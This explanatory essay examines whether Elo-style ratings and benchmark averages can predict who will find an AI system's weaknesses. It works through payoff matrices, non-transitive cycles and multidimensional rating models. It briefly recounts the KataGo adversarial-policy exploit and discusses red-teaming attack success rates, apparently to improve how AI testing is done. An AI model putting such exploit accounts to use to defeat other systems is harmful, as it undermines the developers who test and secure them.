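# Why general skill ratings may fail to predict who can find an AI system's weaknesses

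## What a skill rating is and what it is used to predict

Kellin Pelrine is an American Go player whom the Financial Times placed one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a bot built on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human professional. FAR AI, the research organisation behind the work, includes the games in its collection *Human games*. Pelrine had no computer help during play, but had studied the games of another program that reliably beats KataGo and loses to a novice.

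Go players, chess players and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) all have ratings. A rating is a single number meant to summarise the skill of a player or model, and people use it to predict results, such as who will win a match or which model will give the better answer. People may also take a high rating as a sign that its holder will be good at red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail so that its developers can find and repair its weaknesses. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on how ratings are calculated.

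### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the best-known kind of rating for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The world chess federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, the predicted score of A against B is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. In a game without draws, p is simply the chance that A wins. Only the difference between the two ratings enters the formula. Adding 100 points to everybody would change no prediction, and a rating of 1800 means nothing outside the pool of players among whom its holder earned it.

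Two players with equal ratings each have a predicted score of 0.50. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) lists 0.92 for the 400-point gap because Elo originally worked from the bell curve. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table.

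After a game, each player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − predicted score)

The factor K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, 20 for players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. A player rated 1800 with a K of 20 has a predicted score of 0.24 against an opponent rated 2000, so a win adds 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points and a loss takes away 20 × 0.24 = 4.8. If the player does win 24% of such games, the gains and losses cancel and the rating stays the same.

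That balance is between a player's results and predictions across all the opponents the player meets, so the predictions for individual opponents can still be wrong. A player who always beats one rival and does slightly worse than expected against everyone else can keep the same rating for years.

### From chess to language models

Elo updates ratings one game at a time and gives recent games more weight, which suits people because they improve and decline. When the whole record is available and the players do not change, a more direct method is to fit the Bradley–Terry model, which means finding the ratings that make the entire record most probable. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Each player i has a positive strength γi, and the chance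 that i beats j is γi / (γi + γj). Writing each strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, gives Elo's formula. To fit the model, a computer multiplies together the probabilities that a set of ratings assigns to each recorded result, then adjusts the ratings until the product is as large as possible.

The best-known ranking of language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023 and that a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, runs today. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models they were. The site at first updated Elo ratings after each vote, but the ratings fluctuated too much, so it switched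 to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's announcement of the switch, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains that Bradley–Terry suits the site better than chess-style updating because the organisers have the full history of votes and most models stay the same from month to month. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The code that LMArena later published fits the same model.

On 18 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 422 models using 9,191,536 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, five more than the runner-up and 28 more than the model in tenth place. These gaps are small. Under Elo's formula, voters should prefer the leader to the runner-up just under 51% of the time and to the tenth model about 54% of the time. Arena now prints a range of possible ranks next to each rank. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*,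 Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three votes in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model came first. They chose those three votes for maximum effect, and reversing votes at random hardly changed the overall order. The broad order of a leaderboard is therefore fairly reliable, except among neighbouring models at the top.

A skill rating also predicts something narrower than the word "skill" suggests. An Arena score predicts which of two answers a visitor will prefer on the kinds of prompts visitors bring. The order of the models changes with the prompts. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the text board and fourth on the board for building web pages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh on text and first on both web pages and agent tasks, though with a different effort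 setting on the web-page board.

The other common way to get a single number is to average a model's results over a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Both kinds of number serve as a general capability score, a single measure of a model's broad ability. The two are related because a task can be treated as an opponent, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) do in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Each model then has an average skill and each task an average difficulty. These averages fully describe the data only if each model's score on each task equals the model's skill minus the task's difficulty. The averages don't capture any departure from that pattern.

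Another problem with averages is that they depend on which tasks are chosen. If forty out of fifty tasks test much the same programming ability, the average mostly measures programming. Elo ratings have a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an opponent that a player beats can raise the player's rating.

### What one number leaves out

A payoff matrix is a table of how often each player beats each other player. In the invented three-player example below, each entry is the share of games that the player in that row wins.

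| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.24 | – | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.24 | – | 0.50 |

Results are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The results in the table are cyclic, or non-transitive, because they form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three players win half their games, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal ratings and predicts 0.50 for every match. Every one of those predictions is badly wrong, even though the model was fitted correctly. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that fitted ratings settle exactly when each player's predicted results, summed over all opponents, equal the sum of their actual results, and that many different payoff matrices lead to the same ratings. If A had beaten C in 91% of their games and the rest of the table were unchanged, ratings of 2000, 1800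 and 1600 for A, B and C would have reproduced every entry.

The difference between the actual 0.76 and the predicted 0.50 is an interaction, the part of a result that depends on the particular pairing rather than on either side's average strength. An interaction can occur without a loop. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. These results are transitive, and A is clearly the best of the three. But the best-fitting ratings predict 62%, 62% and 74% for these pairings, so they overestimate A's chances against C, the weakest player, and underestimate them against B.

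Fang and colleagues compare the number of free parameters in a payoff matrix for n players, n(n − 1)/2, with the number in a Bradley–Terry model, n − 1. For Arena's 422 models, that means 421 free ratings summarize 88,831 pairings, so the ratings can leave out a lot about how particular pairs compare. This isn't a problem if the ratings closely predict the results of the pairings, and Balduzzi and colleagues also propose adding more numbers per player for cases where they don't. How closely they do needs to be measured for each game and task.

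In AI testing, the rows of the payoff matrix are instead attackers, the people or models that look for a weakness, and the columns are targets, the systems under test. Each entry is an attack success rate, the share of test goals on which that attacker makes that target fail. Targets do not play one another, so there can be no rock-paper-scissors loop among them. Attackers and targets can still interact, as when an attacker does much better against one target than we would expect from the attacker's average and the target's average.

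Rating people on attacks instead of chess or chat does not remove the difficulty. Arena has done this in RedTeam Arena, a project that ranks models, target phrases and human players together. Its method adds up a separate strength for each component and converts the total into a predicted chance of success. This addresses one worry, because the rating now comes from attacks, but the sum has no term for a player who is good against one model in particular.

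### Three jobs and three claims

People use "finding weaknesses" to mean at least three different jobs. The first is discovering a flaw that nobody knows about, such as a new way of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The second is carrying out an exploit that somebody else has already worked out, which may take real practice or no more than copying a published prompt. The third is recognising a failure in plain view, such as noticing that a confident answer in a transcript is false. This third job is done by an overseer, a person or model that judges another model's output or conduct and should notice failures.

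In the Go case, different parties found the flaw, exploited it by hand and had to recognize the danger. A program found the flaw by training against fixed copies of KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Pelrine, a co-author, then carried out the exploit by hand, and other players have done so since. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of a losing game, often until one move before it lost the decisive stones, so a superhuman player was poor at noticing that it was in trouble, at least in this kind of position. This is limited evidence about chatbots, but it suggests that skill at one of these jobs need not bring skill at the others.

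The claims people make for ratings need separating too. Someone who thinks that a rating predicts who finds weaknesses might mean any of these:

1. Over many targets, attackers with higher ratings succeed more often on average.
2. Against one given target, attackers with higher ratings succeed more often.
3. Among the candidates available, the one with the highest rating will find the most.

One attacker can be better than another on average but worse against a particular target, because averaging over many targets hides how well each attacker does against each one. For example, one attacker might average a 60% success rate across ten targets and another 40%. On the tenth target their success rates could still be 10% and 90%, if they averaged about 66% and 34% on the other nine. A study that reported only the averages would correctly rank the first attacker higher, but a developer who relied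 on that ranking to hire someone to attack the tenth system would choose the wrong one.

Picking the best finder is harder still. A rating may track success against a given target quite well across candidates from beginners to experts, but be a poor guide for choosing among the experts. The experts' ratings are close together, as they are at the top of the Arena board, so small interactions are enough to reorder them. The candidate who would find the most weaknesses may be well down the list.

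Pelrine's wins are evidence against using general Go strength to predict success against KataGo or to choose who should test it. They are very weak evidence about average success against many Go programs, because they involve one family of exploit and a handful of related systems. An experiment that tries many attackers on many language models can show that general capability correlates with average attack success, without showing who would find the most weaknesses in the one system a developer is about to release.

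## When one number can predict who beats whom

One rating per player is enough to reconstruct some payoff matrices exactly, but not enough to approximate others closely. A short calculation on the win rates distinguishes the two kinds and shows what richer rating systems add.

### The loop condition

Under Elo's formula, odds multiply along a chain of players. If A wins 75% of games against B, A's odds are 3 to 1. If B has the same odds against C, then A must have odds of 9 to 1 against C, which is a 90% chance of winning.

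Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a win probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero for an even match, positive for the favourite, and the same size but negative for the underdog. Under Elo's formula, the log-odds between two players are the difference between their ratings, on a scale where one unit equals about 174 Elo points. Around a loop of three players, these differences add up to (rA − rB) + (rB − rC) + (rC − rA), which is zero whatever the ratings are.

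Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this cancellation is the whole test. A set of Elo ratings reproduces a complete payoff matrix if and only if, for every three players i, j and k,

ln(pij/pji) + ln(pjk/pkj) + ln(pki/pik) = 0

where pij is the chance that i beats j. One direction of the proof is the cancellation above. For the other, take any player as a reference point and give everyone else a rating equal to their log-odds against that player. The condition then forces the log-odds between any two players to equal the difference between their ratings.

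Checking loops of three is enough only if every pair has met. Suppose four players have met only in a ring: A against B, B against C, C against D, and D against A. There is no three-player loop to check, but the log-odds around the ring may not sum to zero. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) treats these longer loops as a separate kind of inconsistency. Such loops matter for attack data, where attackers never meet one another.

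### A cycle among Go programs

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, combined a policy network, which proposes moves, with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which quickly play a position out to the end. Its developers also tested versions that used only some of these parts, and matched them against older programs such as Zen, a commercial program that had been among the strongest. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) identifies a cycle in the published results: the value-network version beat the policy-network version, which beat Zen, which beat the value-network version.

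Balduzzi and colleagues fitted two rating systems, ordinary Elo and their own multidimensional Elo (mElo), to the results of Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo. The observed and predicted win rates for the three programs in the cycle were as follows.

| Pairing | Observed | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy network beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
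| Zen beats value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

A win rate of 1.00 has infinite log-odds, so it must be lowered slightly before the loop condition can apply. With 0.99 in its place, the sum is 0.85 + 4.60 + 0.41, or about 5.85, when it should be zero. The value network's odds against the policy network were 7 to 3, and the policy network's adjusted odds against Zen were 99 to 1. Together these would imply odds of 231 to 1 for the value network against Zen, but it won 40% of those games.

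Elo ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Someone using them to choose a program that could beat the value-network version would have picked the policy network over Zen, the lowest rated of the three. But the policy network lost 70% of its games against the value-network version, while Zen won 60%.

The evidence for the cycle depends on Zen's 60% win rate against the value network, and match records of this kind are short. The AlphaGo pairings for which Tuyls and colleagues give sample sizes had between 63 and 133 games. If Zen's result came from about 60 games, the standard error would be around six percentage points, and the two programs could plausibly be evenly matched. The evidence that Elo fails is much stronger, because the loop would still sum to 5.4 even if Zen and the value network were exactly level.

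The cycle included a program from outside the AlphaGo family, and Tuyls and colleagues saw no cycles among the AlphaGo versions alone. The full version of AlphaGo, with all three parts, dominated every other program. Someone relying on a rating list would have identified the best player correctly but misjudged who could beat one of the weaker ones.

### Splitting a payoff matrix into two parts

If a loop sum is not zero, no set of ratings can reproduce the log-odds exactly. To measure how much ratings miss, Jiang and colleagues used the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry. It splits a complete table of log-odds in exactly one way into a transitive part, which a set of ratings can produce, and a cyclic part, in which every player's advantages and disadvantages add up to zero.

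Each player's rating is the average of its log-odds of beating every player, with a match against itself counted as zero. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part. For the Go programs, the ratings are 1.25 for the policy network, 0.15 for the value network and −1.40 for Zen.

| Pairing | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
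|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| Policy network against Zen | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| Zen against value network | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

With three players, the cyclic part is always the loop sum divided by three. The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their squares add up to the squares of the original table, so each has a definite share of the total. Here the cyclic part has 52%. (The exact share depends on the trimming of the 1.00. With 0.999 instead of 0.99 it would be 46%.)

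Jiang and colleagues argue that every ranking should come with such a figure, as a "certificate of reliability". They also distinguish two ways a ranking can be unreliable. If the inconsistencies are mostly local, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be meaningless even though the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is sound. Ratings of testers could then separate novices from experts but still be useless for choosing among the experts.

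The ratings people fit to wins and losses, however, are not quite these averages. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that a Bradley–Terry fit works on win probabilities and not directly on log-odds. When the loop condition fails, some of the cyclic part therefore ends up in the ratings and can distort the order.

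### How mElo adds the missing part

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that giving each player several ratings, say one for openings and one for endgames, does not improve on a single number if the prediction is a weighted sum of the differences between players' ratings. With fixed weights, each player's ratings add up to one number, which is again an Elo rating.

What mElo adds is a term that depends on both players jointly. In the smallest version, each player i has a rating ri and a pair of coordinates (xi, yi). The predicted log-odds of i beating j are

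(ri − rj) + (xi·yj − yi·xj)

The first bracket is ordinary Elo. The second multiplies i's first coordinate by j's second, then subtracts the product of i's second coordinate and j's first. Swapping the players changes its sign, because one player's advantage is the other's disadvantage. It is zero when the two players have identical coordinates.

Geometrically, the second bracket is the area of the parallelogram spanned by two arrows, which run from the origin to the points for players i and j. The area is positive if j's arrow lies anticlockwise from i's and negative if it lies clockwise. The effect is large when the arrows are long and at right angles, and zero when they lie along the same line.

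Rock-paper-scissors shows the term at work. Suppose that each option beats its victim 90% of the time, since a certain win would again mean infinite log-odds. The target is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, for each winning pair. All three ratings are zero, and the coordinates sit at equal spacing on a circle around the origin:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.59 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.80 | 1.38 |
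| Paper | −0.80 | −1.38 |

For rock against scissors, the term is 1.59 × 1.38 − 0 × (−0.80), or about 2.19. For scissors against paper, it is (−0.80) × (−1.38) − 1.38 × (−0.80), or about 2.21. For paper against rock, it is (−0.80) × 0 − (−1.38) × 1.59, or about 2.19. Apart from rounding, all three equal 2.20, which converts back to a 90% chance.

One pair of coordinates can describe one pattern of this kind. More complex matrices need more pairs, each of which adds another area to the sum. As in Elo, all the numbers can be adjusted slightly after each game, in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results.

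Giving each of the eight Go programs one pair of coordinates cut the error from 0.85 to 0.35, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. That improvement deserves some caution, because a model as flexible as mElo was bound to fit more closely. It uses 24 numbers to describe eight programs with only 28 pairings, although constraints on the coordinates leave fewer of those numbers free.

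### Elo can fail without a cycle

The loop condition is stricter than a ban on cycles, so Elo can also go wrong when a consistent ranking exists. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games where this happens.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
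| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

Player 1 beats both others and player 2 beats player 3, so the true order is 1, 2, 3. But if all pairs play equally often, the fitted Elo ratings put player 2 first, 77 points above player 1. They predict that player 2 will win 61% of games against player 1, but player 2 actually wins 45%.

The reason is that player 2 has more wins in total. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that when every pair of players is equally likely to meet, Elo ends up ranking players by their average win rate. Fitted ratings make each player's predicted number of wins equal the actual number. A higher-rated player always has more predicted wins than a lower-rated one, because the formula gives that player a better chance against every shared opponent and favors that player when the two meet. The ratings therefore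 rank players by their total wins.

Whether that order is the right one depends on how strongly transitive the results are. Suppose i is at least an even match for j, and j for k. Okahara and colleagues list three standard grades:

- Under weak transitivity, i has at least an even chance against k.
- Under moderate transitivity, i's chance against k is at least the smaller of the other two chances.
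- Under strong transitivity, it is at least the larger of the two.

Every matrix that Elo can reproduce is strongly transitive. Tang and colleagues note that the average win rate then gives the true order. Elo therefore does too, provided the schedule is even. The example above is only moderately transitive. Player 1 beats player 3 in 55% of games, which matches the smaller of 55% and 95%, but strong transitivity requires at least the larger.

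Bertrand and colleagues propose a different model for such cases, the disc decomposition. It drops the separate rating and keeps only the joint term, so the predicted log-odds are ui·vj − vi·uj. If every v is positive, the same expression can take a more readable form:

log-odds of i beating j = vi × vj × (si − sj), where si = ui/vi

Here s is the player's strength and v is the player's consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, and the two players' consistencies increase or reduce that advantage. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's games are all close to coin flips. If every player's consistency is 1, the formula is Elo's.

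Two scores per player are enough to repair the example. Give players 1, 2 and 3 strengths of 1.00, 0.75 and 0, and consistencies of 0.20, 3.93 and 1. The log-odds of player 1 against player 2 are then 0.20 × 3.93 × 0.25, or about 0.20, which is a 55% chance. Player 1 against player 3 also comes to 0.20, and player 2 against player 3 comes to 2.95, a 95% chance. Player 1 is the strongest of the three but has a very low consistency, which a single rating mistakes for a lack of strength. (Other sets of scores would fit equally well.)

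The same model, called a "disc", can also describe a cycle. Each player is a point with coordinates u and v. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, borderline cases aside, a disc is fully cyclic if the players' points surround the origin, as in the rock-paper-scissors table above, and fully transitive if they do not. A whole payoff matrix is a sum of several discs, at most one of which is transitive.

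One disc therefore predicts poorly when a game has both a hierarchy and a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues mixed an Elo game and a cyclic game in equal parts, then tested several models on results left out of training. The mean squared error was 0.036 for Elo, 0.034 for one disc and 0.0025 for two discs.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, prove that even the transitive components of mElo and the disc decomposition can each misorder the players in a transitive game. They also construct a transitive game that the disc method breaks into two purely cyclic parts. They propose compressing the win margins before fitting Elo, so that a crushing win counts for hardly more than a narrow one, and reversing the compression afterwards. With enough compression and no tied pairs, the ratings always put the players in a transitive game in the right order. In the three-player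 example, player 1 would rank first because it beats two opponents and player 2 beats only one.

### Ratings that depend on the schedule

If the loop condition holds, who plays whom doesn't affect the long-run ratings, as long as matches link all the players together. If it fails, the ratings depend partly on the schedule. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that every matrix that breaks the condition has at least two schedules that lead to different final ratings.

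The proof uses schedules with no loops, in which a player's rating is the sum of the log-odds along the chain of opponents. Any of the three Go programs can rank first under such a schedule, depending on which pair never meets, even though their play stays the same. If the value network and Zen never meet, the value network comes first, 147 points above the policy network, which is 798 points above Zen. If the policy network and Zen never meet, Zen comes first, 70 points above the value network. If the value network and the policy network never meet, the policy network comes first.

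Adding copies of a player changes the schedule less visibly, and it can raise the rating of someone who beats that player. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have the same rating. If a fourth player joins who plays exactly like C, B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to both, so B's rating rises and A's falls. Balduzzi and colleagues report a change of 63 points each way, though solving their own balance condition gives about 72. With a change of 72 points, the ratings predict that B will beat A about 70% of the time, but B still wins only 10% of their games.

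Adding copies of a player can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one B in the pool, fitted ratings give A a 78% chance against C, already below the true 90%. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close games against B outweigh the lopsided games between A and C.

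Near-duplicate tasks distort benchmark averages in a similar way. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three systems average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. Lanctot and colleagues observe that mElo can also be manipulated with copies. Balduzzi and colleagues designed a separate method, Nash averaging, to make copies harmless.

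### Attackers and targets

All of this also applies to attackers and targets. Suppose a generalist and a specialist each try to make three systems fail. The invented figures below are their attack success rates in per cent.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 60 | 60 | 10 | 43.3 |
| Specialist | 5 | 5 | 70 | 26.7 |
| Average | 32.5 | 32.5 | 40 | 35 |

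The generalist's average is higher by almost 17 percentage points, so a leaderboard of attackers would rank the generalist higher. The expected rate for each cell is the attacker's average plus the target's average, minus the overall average of 35. The difference between the actual rate and this expected rate is the residual, which measures the interaction.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
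| Generalist, expected | 40.8 | 40.8 | 48.3 |
| Generalist, residual | +19.2 | +19.2 | −38.3 |
| Specialist, expected | 24.2 | 24.2 | 31.7 |
| Specialist, residual | −19.2 | −19.2 | +38.3 |

Going by the averages, the developer of target 3 would expect the generalist to succeed 48% of the time and the specialist 32%. The true rates are 10% and 70%. A developer who hired the generalist would see nine out of ten attacks fail and might conclude that the system was safe.

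Attackers face only targets, so the shortest loop here has four steps and alternates between the two sides. The generalist usually breaks target 1, target 1 usually withstands the specialist, the specialist usually breaks target 3, and target 3 usually withstands the generalist. The log-odds around this loop sum to about 6.4 (0.41 + 2.94 + 0.85 + 2.20). A single rating per attacker and per target could fit these odds only if the sum were zero.

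The specialist's row of residuals is the generalist's with the signs reversed, so a single hidden ability explains the whole pattern. One attacker knows how to break systems like target 3, while the other knows how to break systems like targets 1 and 2. Balduzzi and colleagues extract such hidden abilities from larger tables with a standard matrix method called the singular value decomposition. It plays the same role for attackers and targets as mElo's extra coordinates do for players.

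The choice of targets matters as much as the choice of opponents in a game. Adding one more system that behaved just like target 3 to the test set would lower the generalist's average to 35% and raise the specialist's to 37.5%. The specialist would then lead the table, although neither attacker's skill had changed.

### What richer models cost

The case for still using one number despite these failures is that estimating additional numbers takes a lot of resources.

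Elo has 421 free ratings for the models on Arena's text leaderboard, and the smallest version of mElo adds 844 coordinates. Okahara and colleagues count (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 numbers in a complete description of the cyclic part for n players, which comes to 88,410 for this leaderboard. Most of those numbers would rest on very few votes, and a model that fits them closely is largely fitting noise. Bertrand and colleagues saw this overfitting when they included randomly generated games in their tests. There was no pattern to learn in those games, and the models with more parameters predicted worse.

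Testing with attackers has the same problem. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 attempts. With ten attackers and ten targets, a team that wants only each attacker's average to that precision needs about ten attempts per pairing, or 1,000 in all. Measuring every pairing that precisely takes 9,600. If each attempt takes a person an hour, only the 1,000-attempt test is realistic.

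Two methods help when match results are limited. Okahara and colleagues use a statistical prior that pulls the cyclic numbers towards zero unless the data give strong evidence for them, so the model stays close to Bradley–Terry when results are few or orderly. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of matches needed. Its method keeps a list of players who could still be the best and schedules the pair whose result is most uncertain, and a second version does the same for mElo. However, the method looks for the best player overall, not the best opponent for one particular player.

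A list of single ratings is also easier to interpret. Anyone can read it from top to bottom, whereas a pair of mElo coordinates means nothing until one compares it with somebody else's. Bertrand and colleagues concede that their scores are harder to interpret when a game is not transitive.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the extra numbers help. A statistical test rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight sets of real results they used. They then had several systems predict each game from the games before it. Three of the eight sets show the range of outcomes. The figures are average prediction losses, so lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693.

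| Data | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional model | Separate win rate for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena, 129 models | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone, 27 types of card deck | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

In tennis, where most pairs of players have met rarely or never, Elo predicts results clearly better than richer models do, even though its assumptions are false. The richer models predict better in Hearthstone, which has few decks and thousands of games for each. Tang and colleagues explain the difference by dividing a model's total error into two parts: the error that would remain with the best possible settings, and the error added by learning those settings from the data. Richer models reduce the first part but increase the second, so they need many games to predict better than Elo.

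The Arena result is the most relevant one for AI, and it suggests that extra coordinates may add little. Even with more than 23,000 votes per model, the multidimensional system did no better than Elo. Votes on chat answers may depend little on which models are paired, beyond each model's overall strength, or visitors' tastes may vary so much that they hide the effect of the pairing. Success at attacking a system could follow a very different pattern.

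The theorems in this section establish what a payoff matrix can look like, but not how often real ones look that way.

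## How far real games fit a single ranking

Most games that people play seriously have clear levels of skill, and most also have styles that do well against some opponents and badly against others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the balance between these two features changes predictably with skill.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

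All possible strategies for a game can be pictured as a shape, with the strongest at the top and the width at each height showing how much the strategies there beat one another in loops. The hypothesis is that this shape resembles a spinning top. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles counter one another. It narrows towards the top, where results depend mostly on skill, and towards the bottom, because very few strategies lose to everything.

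If this is right, a single rating is least reliable among average players and most reliable among the best, so ratings would predict well who can beat a very strong program.

Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width with a method they call Nash clustering. A Nash equilibrium in these games is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Nash clustering finds the equilibrium of the whole payoff matrix and puts every strategy in that mixture into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies, finds the equilibrium of what remains, and repeats until no strategies are left. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most even probabilities.

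The order of the clusters shows strength, and their sizes show how non-transitive the game is at each level. If one player beats everybody, one loses to everybody, and the other three beat one another in a loop, the clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, a small version of the spinning-top shape. In a game with a strict ranking, every cluster has one member. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that each cluster as a group at least breaks even against every later cluster, though a single member may still lose to a player in a later one.

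### Nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues define a strategy as a complete plan that fixes a move for every position. Even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 strategies, so they had to take samples. For eight small board games, they built 2,000 computer players from standard search algorithms. They varied how far the players looked ahead, used 50 random seeds for each setting to add variety, and included some players that tried to lose. Every pair played twice, taking turns to move first. After they removed duplicates, about 1,000 players per game remained on average. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used results among 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game.

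All nine games had their largest clusters at middling strength. The method does not always produce this shape. In Blotto, a game from game theory in which each side divides its units among several fields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased.

However, the boards were tiny (3×3 and 4×4 for Go, instead of the usual 19×19), and chess was not among the nine games. The way the players were built may also explain part of the narrowing. Many of them moved at random whenever their search did not reach the end of the game, which produced much of their variety. Players that looked further ahead needed fewer random moves, so they had fewer ways to differ. Czarnecki and colleagues also caution that the shape for StarCraft describes AlphaStar's training and not necessarily the game itself.

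### A cycle of 2^1000 strategies

The hypothesis also implies that very long loops exist among fairly weak strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with more than 300 digits. The construction works as follows:

1. Divide the board into two halves of 180 points each, leaving the centre point empty. Black plays only in one half and White only in the other, so nobody captures anything.
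2. Each player can fill its half in any order. There are more than 2^1000 possible orders, so a player can use the order of its moves to tell the opponent its identity number.
3. After 360 moves, both players know both numbers. They look up the pair in a table, fixed in advance, of who should beat whom.
4. The player that the table marks as the loser resigns.

The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous loop. The rules of Go therefore do not force results to be transitive, and the same argument covers chess and StarCraft. But the proof does not describe players who are trying to win. Its strategies spend 360 moves exchanging numbers, and then one side gives up as prearranged. Czarnecki and colleagues describe such strategies as very weak and unlikely to occur in human play. The evidence that loops become rare near the top comes from the sampled games, not from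 the proof.

### Chess and Xiangqi players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion games from the websites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They analyzed a sample of 120,000 Lichess games per month from 2013 to 2020, or about 1.4 million per year, plus a year of games from the other site.

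Most pairs of people never play each other, so Sanjaya and colleagues treated narrow bands of ratings as the players. They combined all games between two bands into one entry of the payoff matrix, computed Nash clusters, and counted loops of three bands. In every year and on both sites, both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, the range that includes most players. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because they have to learn to counter so many different styles.

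This evidence is weaker than a billion games might suggest. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the entry with the result Elo's formula predicts, and these entries cannot form a loop among themselves. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where players are scarce. In the middle, chance alone can produce loops. Elo's formula predicts that a player with a ten-point lead will score 51.4%, and it takes roughly 4,600 games to distinguish that reliably from 50%. A spinning top could therefore appear even if Elo's formula predicted every average score exactly.

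Averaging results within rating bands also hides how particular players do against each other. If one player rated 1500 regularly beats a particular player rated 1900, the average for players with similar ratings won't show it.

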